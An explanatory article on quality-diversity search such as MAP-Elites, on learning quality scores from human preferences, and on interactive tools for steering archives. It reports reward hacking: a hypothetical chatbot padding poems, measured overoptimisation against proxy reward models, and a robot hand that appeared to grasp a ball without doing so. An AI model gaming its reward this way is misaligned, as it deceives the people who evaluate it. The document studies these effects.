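# Quality-diversity search guided by human feedback

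## What is quality-diversity search, and where can human judgement enter it?

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that look for many good solutions to a problem, with the solutions differing in ways the user has chosen. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve a design by copying it with small random changes and keeping the copies that do better. A quality-diversity program for walking robots returns the fastest robot it found for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and heavy or tall and light, whereas an ordinary optimisation program returns only the fastest robot it found overall.

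Such a program needs a quality score for every solution, by which solutions compete, and a descriptor, a short list of numbers that record how the solution behaves or looks. Both are easy to define for a six-legged robot. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, scored each gait by the distance the robot covered in five seconds and described it by the share of that time each leg spent on the ground. Nobody has comparable formulas for a picture or a short story, but a person can pick the better of two pictures or say which two of three are most alike. Some researchers now use such judgements, or models that imitate them, in place of formulas.

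### From one best solution to many

Most search algorithms rely on the rule of thumb that small changes to good solutions lead to better ones. This rule fails on deceptive problems, where a search must pass through worse solutions to reach the best one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, because the wearer has to push them together first.

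Their remedy, novelty search, drops the quality score altogether and rewards a solution for behaving unlike anything seen before. The novelty of a solution $x$ is its average distance, in behaviour, from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ among current and stored past solutions:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The formula doesn't include the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested it on simulated robots that had to drive through mazes with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for ending near the goal, evolution solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as when they picked parents at random (4 of 40). When they rewarded robots for stopping in new places, it solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

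They also found that novelty search can fail. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space, which had endless new places to stop, nearly all of them useless. Novelty search then reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the goal-directed version. Novelty search works well only when the possible differences are limited or mostly relevant.

Novelty alone also doesn't make the results good. Lehman and Stanley (2011) addressed this in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*. They evolved virtual creatures, described each by its height, mass and number of active joints, and rewarded it both for an unusual build and for travelling farther than the 15 creatures closest to it in build. A very tall, very light creature, though poorly built for moving, therefore had to beat only other tall, light creatures.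 Single runs often kept one-legged, four-legged and worm-like creatures, whereas earlier systems had settled on one body plan. However, the best creature didn't travel as far as the best one found when every creature competed with every other.

*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) explains how quality-diversity methods, which Pugh and colleagues had named a year earlier, differ from older methods that also return several answers. Multi-objective optimisation returns the best trade-offs between two or more goals, such as speed and cost, so it discards a tall, heavy robot that is both slow and expensive. Quality-diversity search keeps that robot as long as it is the fastest of the tall, heavy ones, because the method treats every region of the descriptor space as equally worth filling.

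### MAP-Elites, step by step

Later work mostly builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The name stands for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, where a phenotype is the finished organism as opposed to its genes. MAP-Elites replaces the shifting neighbourhoods of local competition with a fixed grid. The user divides each number in the descriptor into intervals, so that height and weight together form a grid of boxes. The grid is the archive, and each box is a cell. A cell holds at most one solution, its elite, which is the best found there so far.

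The program generates some random solutions, puts them in their cells, and then repeats five steps until the time or computing budget runs out:

1. Pick a parent at random from the elites in the archive, each with the same chance.
2. Make a randomly altered copy of it, or mix it with another elite.
3. Run the new solution, in simulation or in reality, and measure its quality and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell to which that descriptor belongs.
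5. If the cell is empty, or if the newcomer scores higher than the elite there, store the newcomer. Otherwise discard it.

The program cannot directly generate a design for a chosen empty cell. It can measure a robot's energy use, for example, only by running the robot, and many designs share the same height, weight and energy use, so no formula can compute a design from its cell. Some cells stay empty permanently because no physically possible robot would fit them.

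The many inferior solutions kept in the archive serve as stepping stones to better ones. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites, they found that the lineages had passed through many distant regions of the archive. They also compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search plus local competition, and random sampling, on a task in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites did best on all four measures, including the quality of the single best network. This reverses the trade-off in the creature experiment, probably because the retina task is deceptive, and suggests that what a search gives up for diversity depends on the problem. Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment in it, so the size of MAP-Elites' lead deserves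 less weight than the stepping-stone mechanism.

*MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (Faldor, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the opposite danger with a thought experiment in which a robot's quality is the energy it saves and its descriptor is its final position. The highest-quality robot is one that never moves. If every change to a parent pushes towards higher quality, all the offspring end up in the same spot, in a cell that already has its elite, and the archive stops growing.

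A grid becomes impractical when it has many axes. Ten intervals on each of two axes make a hundred cells, but ten on each of six axes, one per leg of the hexapod, make a million. The variant that Vassiliades and Mouret used keeps the same five steps but lets the user fix the number of cells beforehand. It spreads that many points evenly through the descriptor space and assigns each solution to the nearest point.

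### Scoring an archive

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, write the aim of the search as a sum over the $s$ cells of the archive:

$$\text{total} = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_s, \qquad q_i = \max\{\, f(x) : d(x) \text{ lies in cell } i \,\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the quality of solution $x$, $d(x)$ is its descriptor, and $q_i$ is the highest quality that any possible solution in cell $i$ could have. The total is the sum of $q_i$ over all cells. No program can examine every possible solution, so in practice researchers sum the quality of the elites found so far, which gives the QD score. They usually report it alongside coverage, the share of cells that hold a solution, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still measures performance by both.

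A toy archive with four cells shows how the numbers change. Three cells hold robots with speeds of 7, 5 and 3, and the fourth is empty. The search then produces a tall, heavy robot with a speed of 4.

| Cell | Elite before | Elite after |
|---|---|---|
| Short and light | 7 | 7 |
| Short and heavy | 5 | 5 |
| Tall and light | 3 | 3 |
| Tall and heavy | empty | 4 |
| **QD score** | **15** | **19** |
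| **Coverage** | **75%** | **100%** |

A search for the single fastest robot would have discarded the newcomer because it already had a robot that scored 7. The archive keeps the newcomer because the 7 is in a different cell. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026), which applies the idea to chemistry, also accepts any solution that discovers an empty cell, regardless of its fitness.

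Suppose the search now produces a robot with a speed of 6. If it is short and light, it is slower than the existing robot with a speed of 7, so the QD score stays at 19. If it is short and heavy, it replaces the robot with a speed of 5, and the score rises to 20. If it is tall and light, it replaces the robot with a speed of 3, and the score rises to 22. How much the same speed adds to the score depends on the robot's descriptor, which determines which existing robot it has to beat.

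If qualities can be negative, filling a new cell can lower the QD score. For example, a new solution with quality −2 would fill the empty cell but reduce the total from 15 to 13. Researchers commonly rescale qualities to a fixed range before adding them up, as *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does, and a range that starts at zero removes the problem. Coverage depends on which cells the denominator includes. Mouret and Clune counted only the cells that a solution can fill, while other authors divide by all cells, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

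### Learning a score from comparisons

Where no formula for quality exists, the usual substitute is a reward model, a model that learns from people's choices to predict how much they will like an output. The raw material is the preference judgement, an answer to the question which of several solutions is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of a simulated agent and picks the better one, or marks them as equal. The method assumes that each clip has a hidden value, and that the chance of choosing clip A over clip B depends on the two values like this:

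$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ is the reward the model predicts for clip A, summed over the clip's length. If both clips have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if it leads by three, about 95 per cent. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

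The reward model then serves as the target for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. This combination is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides it into four repeating phases: the agent acts and the program stores clips of its behaviour, a labeller compares pairs of clips, the program refits the reward model to the answers, and the agent trains on the new reward. Developers of language models and image generators use it to bring outputs closer to what people ask for. The reward is still only an estimate of what people prefer, so an agent that optimises it hard enough can earn more reward without behaving in ways people like more.

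The formula uses only differences in value, so adding ten points to every clip of the same length changes no prediction. A reward model therefore has no natural zero. The QD score does depend on where zero lies, so anyone using a reward model in an archive has to set the scale before summing over cells.

The other consequence is that disagreement between labellers can be lost. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the common assumption that one true reward function, which nobody can observe, generated all the choices. If half the labellers like spare prose and half like ornate prose, the best fit gives both styles the same value, just as it would if nobody cared either way. Ding and colleagues make the related complaint that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in practice, mostly maximises a model of averaged preferences, which makes it poorly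 suited to tasks where people want varied answers. An archive could keep the best spare text and the best ornate text in separate cells, if its descriptor distinguishes the two styles.

### Three places for a person in the loop

The most obvious place for human judgement is the quality score. A reward model measures quality in step 3, and the rest of MAP-Elites runs unchanged. People's preferences then determine which solution wins each cell, but not where the cells lie. An unusual solution that most people dislike therefore stays in the collection unless a better one appears in the same cell.

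People can also choose the parents. Step 1 picks them at random, but nothing else in the algorithm depends on that. Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested a version that favours parents with unusual behaviour and keeps the same rule for replacing elites. A person can change the same step by looking over the archive and picking promising solutions as parents. This needs no trained model, and the risk is small. A bad pick wastes some evaluations, but it cannot replace a good elite with a worse solution, because step 5 still compares scores.

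The third place human judgement can enter is the descriptor, where a person judges which of several solutions are most alike. Ding and colleagues show an evaluator three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. They use the answers to train a model that computes the descriptor, in place of a hand-written formula. They add that a simple program or another AI system can answer instead of a person. These similarity judgements change the boundaries of the cells, and therefore which solutions compete with each other.

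The differences that interest people may do little to help the search. In a maze, a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit, so its final position is a descriptor that also leads towards quality. The number of legs on a creature is not, since new leg counts do not make better walkers. Pugh, Soros and Stanley observe that most published applications use descriptors that, like leg count, do not lead towards quality, and that in their earlier experiments such descriptors often slowed the discovery of passable solutions. One remedy they tested keeps two archives at once, one for the differences the user wants and one for differences that help the search.

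People can judge which pictures are better or which are alike, and the two kinds of judgement train different models. Suppose we have a sharp photograph of a house, a blurred photograph of the same house and a fine watercolour of it. Most people would prefer both the sharp photograph and the watercolour to the blurred photograph, but would say that the two photographs are most alike. A reward model trained on the preferences gives each picture one number, with the sharp photograph and the watercolour close together at the top. A similarity model gives each picture a position, with the two photographs side by side and the watercolour some way off. If the reward were used as the descriptor, the sharp photograph and the watercolour would land in the same cell and one of them would be discarded.

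Lehman and Stanley ran a similar experiment in their maze, though without human judges. They described each robot's behaviour only by its score, the distance from the goal, so novelty search treated two robots in opposite corners as identical if they were equally far from the goal. The search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. Loss of detail does not explain the drop. They also tried rounding each robot's final position to a square on a grid, so that only neighbouring robots looked the same. Performance held up on all but the two coarsest grids, and even a grid of sixteen squares made the search only about three times slower.

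## What goes wrong when a single learned preference is optimised?

Developers usually use a reward model to find the outputs it scores highest. Suppose a company trains a chatbot this way to write poems. If the reward model overrates length, the chatbot will game the score by padding its poems, which is known as reward hacking. Its scores will rise while the poems get worse. The reward model also averages over people who disagree, so if 60 per cent of readers like rhyme and 40 per cent dislike it, the chatbot will rhyme every time and give 40 per cent of readers poems they dislike. Even if all readers had the same taste, the poems might lose variety, because the chatbot might write nearly the same one each time although readers would have liked many others just as much.

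A reward model that predicted readers' choices perfectly would stop the padding, but the chatbot would still rhyme every time and repeat itself. This is because most readers prefer rhyme, and scoring each poem separately doesn't reward it for differing from the last one.

### Gaming the score

Measuring gaming takes a lot of human work, because people have to keep judging outputs as the optimisation goes on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to judge 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller reward models, which they called proxies, on those judgements. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and each approximated the gold model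 as an ordinary reward model approximates human judgement. The researchers then selected answers that a proxy scored highly and checked their gold scores.

One way to select is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The larger $n$ is, the more the kept answers differ from what the model ordinarily writes. Gao and colleagues measured this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n it depends only on $n$:

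$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is zero for one answer and about 5.9 for a thousand. The gold score, counted from the starting model's average, followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further drift lowers it. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b) = 2.5$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b = 5$.

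| $d$ | KL | Answers per prompt (approx.) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

In this example, picking from 22,000 answers gives no better result than picking from 147. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and tested it on a run with $n$ up to 60,000, where its predictions held.

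Sampling 200 billion answers per prompt is impractical, but training can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the gold score again rose and then fell, following the curve $d\,(a - b \ln d)$. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence to get the same effect, so a given $d$ means different amounts of optimisation under different methods. They did not fit a curve for evolutionary search, so their results cannot be used to predict how many generations of MAP-Elites can run against a reward model before the gold score starts to fall.

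The true score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. If the proxy score were just the true score plus well-behaved random noise, the top scorer would often be a lucky answer, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of systematic error. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They expect errors of this kind to cause most of the decline. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

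These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. They also did not cover cases where people's choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an example from earlier work, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. Even a perfect model of the raters' choices would have rewarded this behaviour.

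Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much extra comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons in the training data and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

The derivation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, and a limit of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ draws. However, $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation risks gaming the proxy.

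The 2022 curves showed that a peak exists. Under the new rule, the height of that peak depends on the amount of data, so developers with few comparisons have a reason to optimise less. The rule also implies that adding data raises the peak slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best achievable result by only about 40 per cent.

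To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With error-free labels, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. When about a third of the labels were wrong, it accounted for about 95 to 96 per cent, and for the smallest proxy a plain $\ln M$ fitted equally well. They have not yet tested the rule with human choices or by training a language model against the proxy. The formula doesn't describe how far the gold score falls after its peak, so it supplements the 2022 curves.

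An archive could in principle limit gaming if one of its axes tracks the feature that the reward model overrates. For example, if the reward model overrates length, making length an axis means that padded poems can win only the cells for long poems, instead of every cell. But filling cells with unusual solutions also adds a risk, because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about solutions unlike its training data. Which effect is larger is an open question.

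### Averaging over people who disagree

Suppose 60 per cent of a writing tool's users prefer spare prose and 40 per cent prefer ornate prose, and the developers train one reward model on everybody's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, spare prose scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap is small, but a program that looks for the highest score will choose spare prose every time, so 40 per cent of users never get the style they prefer.

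Developers usually keep a model close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence times a weight $\lambda$. The best model under this penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability after training, and $r(y)$ is the reward. Suppose the starting model writes each style half the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model writes spare prose 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of users who like it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, giving about 58 to 1, so the model writes spare prose 98 per cent of the time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites 2024 work by Chakraborty and colleagues, which found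 that training on a single reward can amplify majority preferences to near-total dominance.

The reward model is accurate here, since 60 per cent of users do prefer spare prose. More comparisons reduce gaming, but here they would only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise lists differences between annotators among the causes of narrowed output that persist as preference data grows.

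Such disagreement is common in open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. The judges often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well on answers the judges disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

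A diverse set of texts can solve this problem only if users can choose from it. If the tool picks a style at random, spare 60 per cent of the time and ornate 40 per cent, the chance that a user gets their preferred style is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. Always writing spare prose would satisfy more users, at 60 per cent. If the tool shows one text in each style, every user finds the one they prefer.

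Keeping the two styles in separate cells is not enough if the same reward model scores both. Its scores determine which text wins the ornate cell, but it was trained mostly on choices by people who prefer spare prose. The winner may be the ornate text those people dislike least, rather than the one that lovers of ornate prose would pick.

### Losing variety

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates loss of variety with a chatbot that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same one each time. Nobody has gamed a score, and the users may agree about what is funny. Even if the joke is as good as any other, repeating it is of no use to anyone.

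Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Karouzos and colleagues have since measured when during training variety falls. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They gave each version 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and collected 16 answers to every prompt. They used a second model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured variety as the average distance between embeddings.

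Two of the training lines have three stages. The model first imitates example answers. It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety of the base model, which is the model before any of these stages.

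| Training line | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both lines, imitation removed more variety than the preference stage did. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep early drop to copying answers from only two teacher models. It had little variety left to lose when preference training began. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its first stage and regained some variety by imitating a broader set of sources. Preference training then reduced its variety by 23 points. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because a GPT model judged some of the pairs.

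Some of the variety was lost in making the answers better. On a creative writing task, the 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while those from the trained Think and Instruct models were as varied as about 2.6. Yet a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. The Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning, so counting only different words and phrases would not have revealed the loss.

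On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following exact instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of programming problems.

Finished chatbots also give similar answers to the same request, both within one model and across models. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

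However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but measuring how much would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. About 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, mostly in those that offered several metaphors.

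In other work from 2026, the size of the effect varies with the task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used prompts for which every option should come up equally often, but the models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, on some datasets, some models produce more variety than the texts they are meant to match.

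Preference data can cause narrowing even if the reward model copies the raters perfectly. Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to favour text that feels familiar, a habit they call typicality bias. They write the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus a bonus for being typical, with the base model's probability as the measure of typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

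Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\lambda}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the base model produces one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, so the trained model produces the more common one $2^6 = 64$ times as often. A weak bias that only breaks ties between good answers can therefore make most of them rare in the model's output.

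*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and $\alpha$ was estimated at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The pairs matched only on correctness, so typical answers may also have been clearer or better organised, and some of the measured bias may be a preference for good writing.

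An archive handles repetition directly, since a joke takes up one cell however often the model generates it. But the archive can't store jokes the model never generates, so its value depends on how varied the model's jokes still are after training.

Much of the base model's diversity seems to survive preference optimisation. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers together with the probability of each, and in creative writing measured diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as when they asked for one answer at a time. The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When people rated the variety of the jokes from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01, but asking for five jokes without probabilities reached 2.93, so most of the gain came from asking for a list.

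Schaeffer and colleagues also raised measured diversity by changing the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so their result provides little evidence about better prompts. An archive can use any variety that such prompts bring out, but if training has removed some variety altogether, it would have to come from another model or from retraining.

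## How do people steer an archive by choosing from it?

A person can guide an evolutionary search by choosing results, without scoring them. The program shows a set of pictures, the person picks the ones they like, and the program mixes and randomly alters those to make the next set. Researchers call this interactive evolution. It is older than quality-diversity search, and Richard Dawkins described such a program in 1986.

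### Breeding pictures by choice

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let anyone breed pictures this way. Secretan, Beato and colleagues explain in *Picbreeder* (2011) that a user sees 15 pictures at a time and selects between one and 14 as parents. Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions that takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour. A symmetrical function helps make faces, and a sine wave makes repeated parts. The program alters the network's connections and gradually adds functions, so the pictures can become more intricate.

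Secretan and colleagues also generated pictures by letting a program choose the parents at random. The results had structure but looked like nothing familiar, whereas users bred recognisable faces, fish and landscapes.

The main difficulty is fatigue. One person usually lasts 10 to 20 generations, which on Picbreeder is at most about 300 pictures. One of the automatic searches described below tests about 260,000 candidates before a person has to choose. According to course slides from UT Austin, people also find it harder to stay interested in abstract domains, where progress is less obvious.

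Picbreeder's remedy was branching, which let users breed from pictures that others had published. The average published picture went through 20 generations in its final session but 151 in total, because about ten earlier sessions had contributed to it.

Branching also avoids averaging over people who disagree. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, pooled its visitors' votes and bred a new generation after every 300. It produced only 25 generations in 14 months, and voters with different aims could cancel each other out. On Picbreeder, a user who wants a face and a user who wants a landscape can start two branches from the same picture.

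Pictures bred over more generations weren't rated much higher. The correlation between a picture's total generations and its average rating was only 0.09, and the top-rated pictures had 154 generations behind them on average, almost the same as the 151 for all pictures. Ratings were a better guide to which pictures were worth breeding from, since top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture. Even so, most top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, so deleting the lower-rated pictures would have cut off many lineages that led to top-rated ones.

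According to the UT Austin slides, systems like Picbreeder inspired novelty search. Picbreeder keeps every picture that users publish, about 7,500 by 2010, without dividing them into cells where they compete. People find pictures by tags and ratings. An archive with cells can do some of this sorting for them, and researchers have tried several ways of letting a person steer one.

### Moving a window over the archive

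MAP-Elites draws its parents from the whole archive. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, draw them only from a small window of cells around the user's last choice. Their test problem is the floor plan of a flat. One axis of the archive measures how compact the rooms are, and the other measures how close the corners are to right angles. Within a cell, the plan whose room sizes best match the specification wins. The archive has 64 × 64 cells and the window has 9 × 9, about 2 per cent of the total. The search repeats four steps:

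1. The program shows the user four plans from inside the window.
2. The user picks one.
3. The program centres the window on that plan's cell.
4. The program draws 10,000 parents from the window, alters them, and stores the offspring by the usual rule for replacing elites.

Offspring can land outside the window, so the archive still grows at its edges. The program keeps a second archive of plans that break a rule, for example by lacking a door, because altering one may produce a valid plan.

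Sfikas and colleagues tested the method with 12 artificial users, each a simple rule such as "pick the plan with the most compact rooms". They compared it with a version of MAP-Elites that ignored the user. The table covers the runs in which the program picked its four plans from near the corners of the window. It gives the number of artificial users for whom each search did significantly better after ten choices.

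| Measure | Unguided search better | Window search better |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 12 | 0 |
| QD score | 12 | 0 |
| Highest quality of any plan | 0 | 0 |
| Average match to the user's rule | 0 | 12 |
| Best match to the user's rule | 1 | 9 |

The window search gave up global exploration in every case. Its lead in average match is unsurprising, because it fills the archive mostly with plans near the ones the user picked. Its lead in best match is better evidence that it helps, since a user needs only one plan.

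The window adjusts slowly when a user's preferences change. Its centre can move at most four cells along each axis per choice, so a user who reverses direction has to move it back gradually. One artificial user preferred compact rooms for the first five choices and the opposite after that. Five choices after the switch, the window search was still catching up with the unguided search, though it had overtaken it by the twenty-fifth choice. Sfikas and colleagues consider ten choices a realistic number before a person tires, so a real user might stop before the window search recovers.

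### Modelling which designs a person chose

Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019) change the quality score in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, whereas a window changes where the search looks for parents. The program first fills an archive without guidance, and the user then selects some designs and rejects the rest. An earlier method, which they call seeding, restarted the search with only the selected designs in the archive, but random changes could still move the offspring back towards rejected designs. Hagg and colleagues call this user selection drift.

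To measure drift, the program places all the designs on a two-dimensional map, where designs with similar parameters lie close together. It then trains a model that can place new designs on the same map. If $\delta_S$ is the distance from a new design $x$ to the nearest selected design, and $\delta_R$ the distance to the nearest rejected one, the drift $d$ and the adjusted quality $f'$ are

$$d(x) = \frac{\delta_S}{\delta_S + \delta_R}, \qquad f'(x) = f(x)\,\bigl(1 - w\,d(x)\bigr)$$

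Here $f$ is the original quality and $w$ sets the penalty's strength. A design at distance 1 from the nearest selected design and 3 from the nearest rejected one has a drift of 0.25. If its quality is 8 and $w = 1$, its adjusted quality is 6. A penalised design can still occupy an empty cell, because Hagg and colleagues would rather show the user a doubtful design than none.

The best weight depends on the task, and the best values in their tests were 10 and 200. Taken literally, the formula with $w = 10$ multiplies quality by a negative number once drift exceeds 0.1, so it ranks the better of two designs with equal drift below the worse one. Subtracting a penalty from the quality score instead would avoid this.

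The tests used a maze whose inner ring had three exits. The archive sorted paths by where they ended, and shorter paths to the same place scored higher. A fixed rule stood in for the user and selected the paths that left the inner ring by one exit. In the first task, the program evolved the path directly, as seven points. In the second, it evolved the 92 weights of a neural network that steered a robot. The table gives the median share of designs that used the correct exit and the median share that used the wrong exit.

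| Method | Path: right / wrong | Robot: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% / 66% | 33% / 66% |
| Seeding only | 65% / 18% | 44% / 52% |
| Penalty only | 58% / 39% | 60% / 39% |
| Both | 72% / 7% | 60% / 36% |

The archive's axes didn't record which exit a path took from the inner ring, and two paths to the same place can take different exits. The penalty changed which design each cell kept, so the user could still express a preference about the exit.

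It worked less well for the robot because the map compares network weights, and a small change in the weights can send the robot through a different exit. With both methods combined, the median drift in the robot task was only 0.02, yet 36 per cent of the designs used the wrong exit. This resembles gaming a reward model, with the drift measure in place of the reward. Hagg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviour directly in such cases.

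The rule could also sort a whole archive of up to 900 designs at once. A person would tire long before sorting that many, although the earlier seeding method reduced the work by grouping similar designs into classes for the user to choose from.

### Changing the axes and editing the designs

*Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for drawing the rooms of a computer-game dungeon, in which the designer can change the axes while the search is running. The designer paints a room with floor, wall, treasure and enemy tiles, and the program shows alternative rooms from its archive beside it. The designer can replace the drawing with one of these or keep editing.

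The designer chooses two axes from a menu of five:

- symmetry;
- similarity to the designer's own room;
- linearity, which is higher when there are fewer routes between the doors;
- the number of spatial patterns, such as corridors and chambers;
- the number of larger patterns, such as ambushes and treasure rooms.

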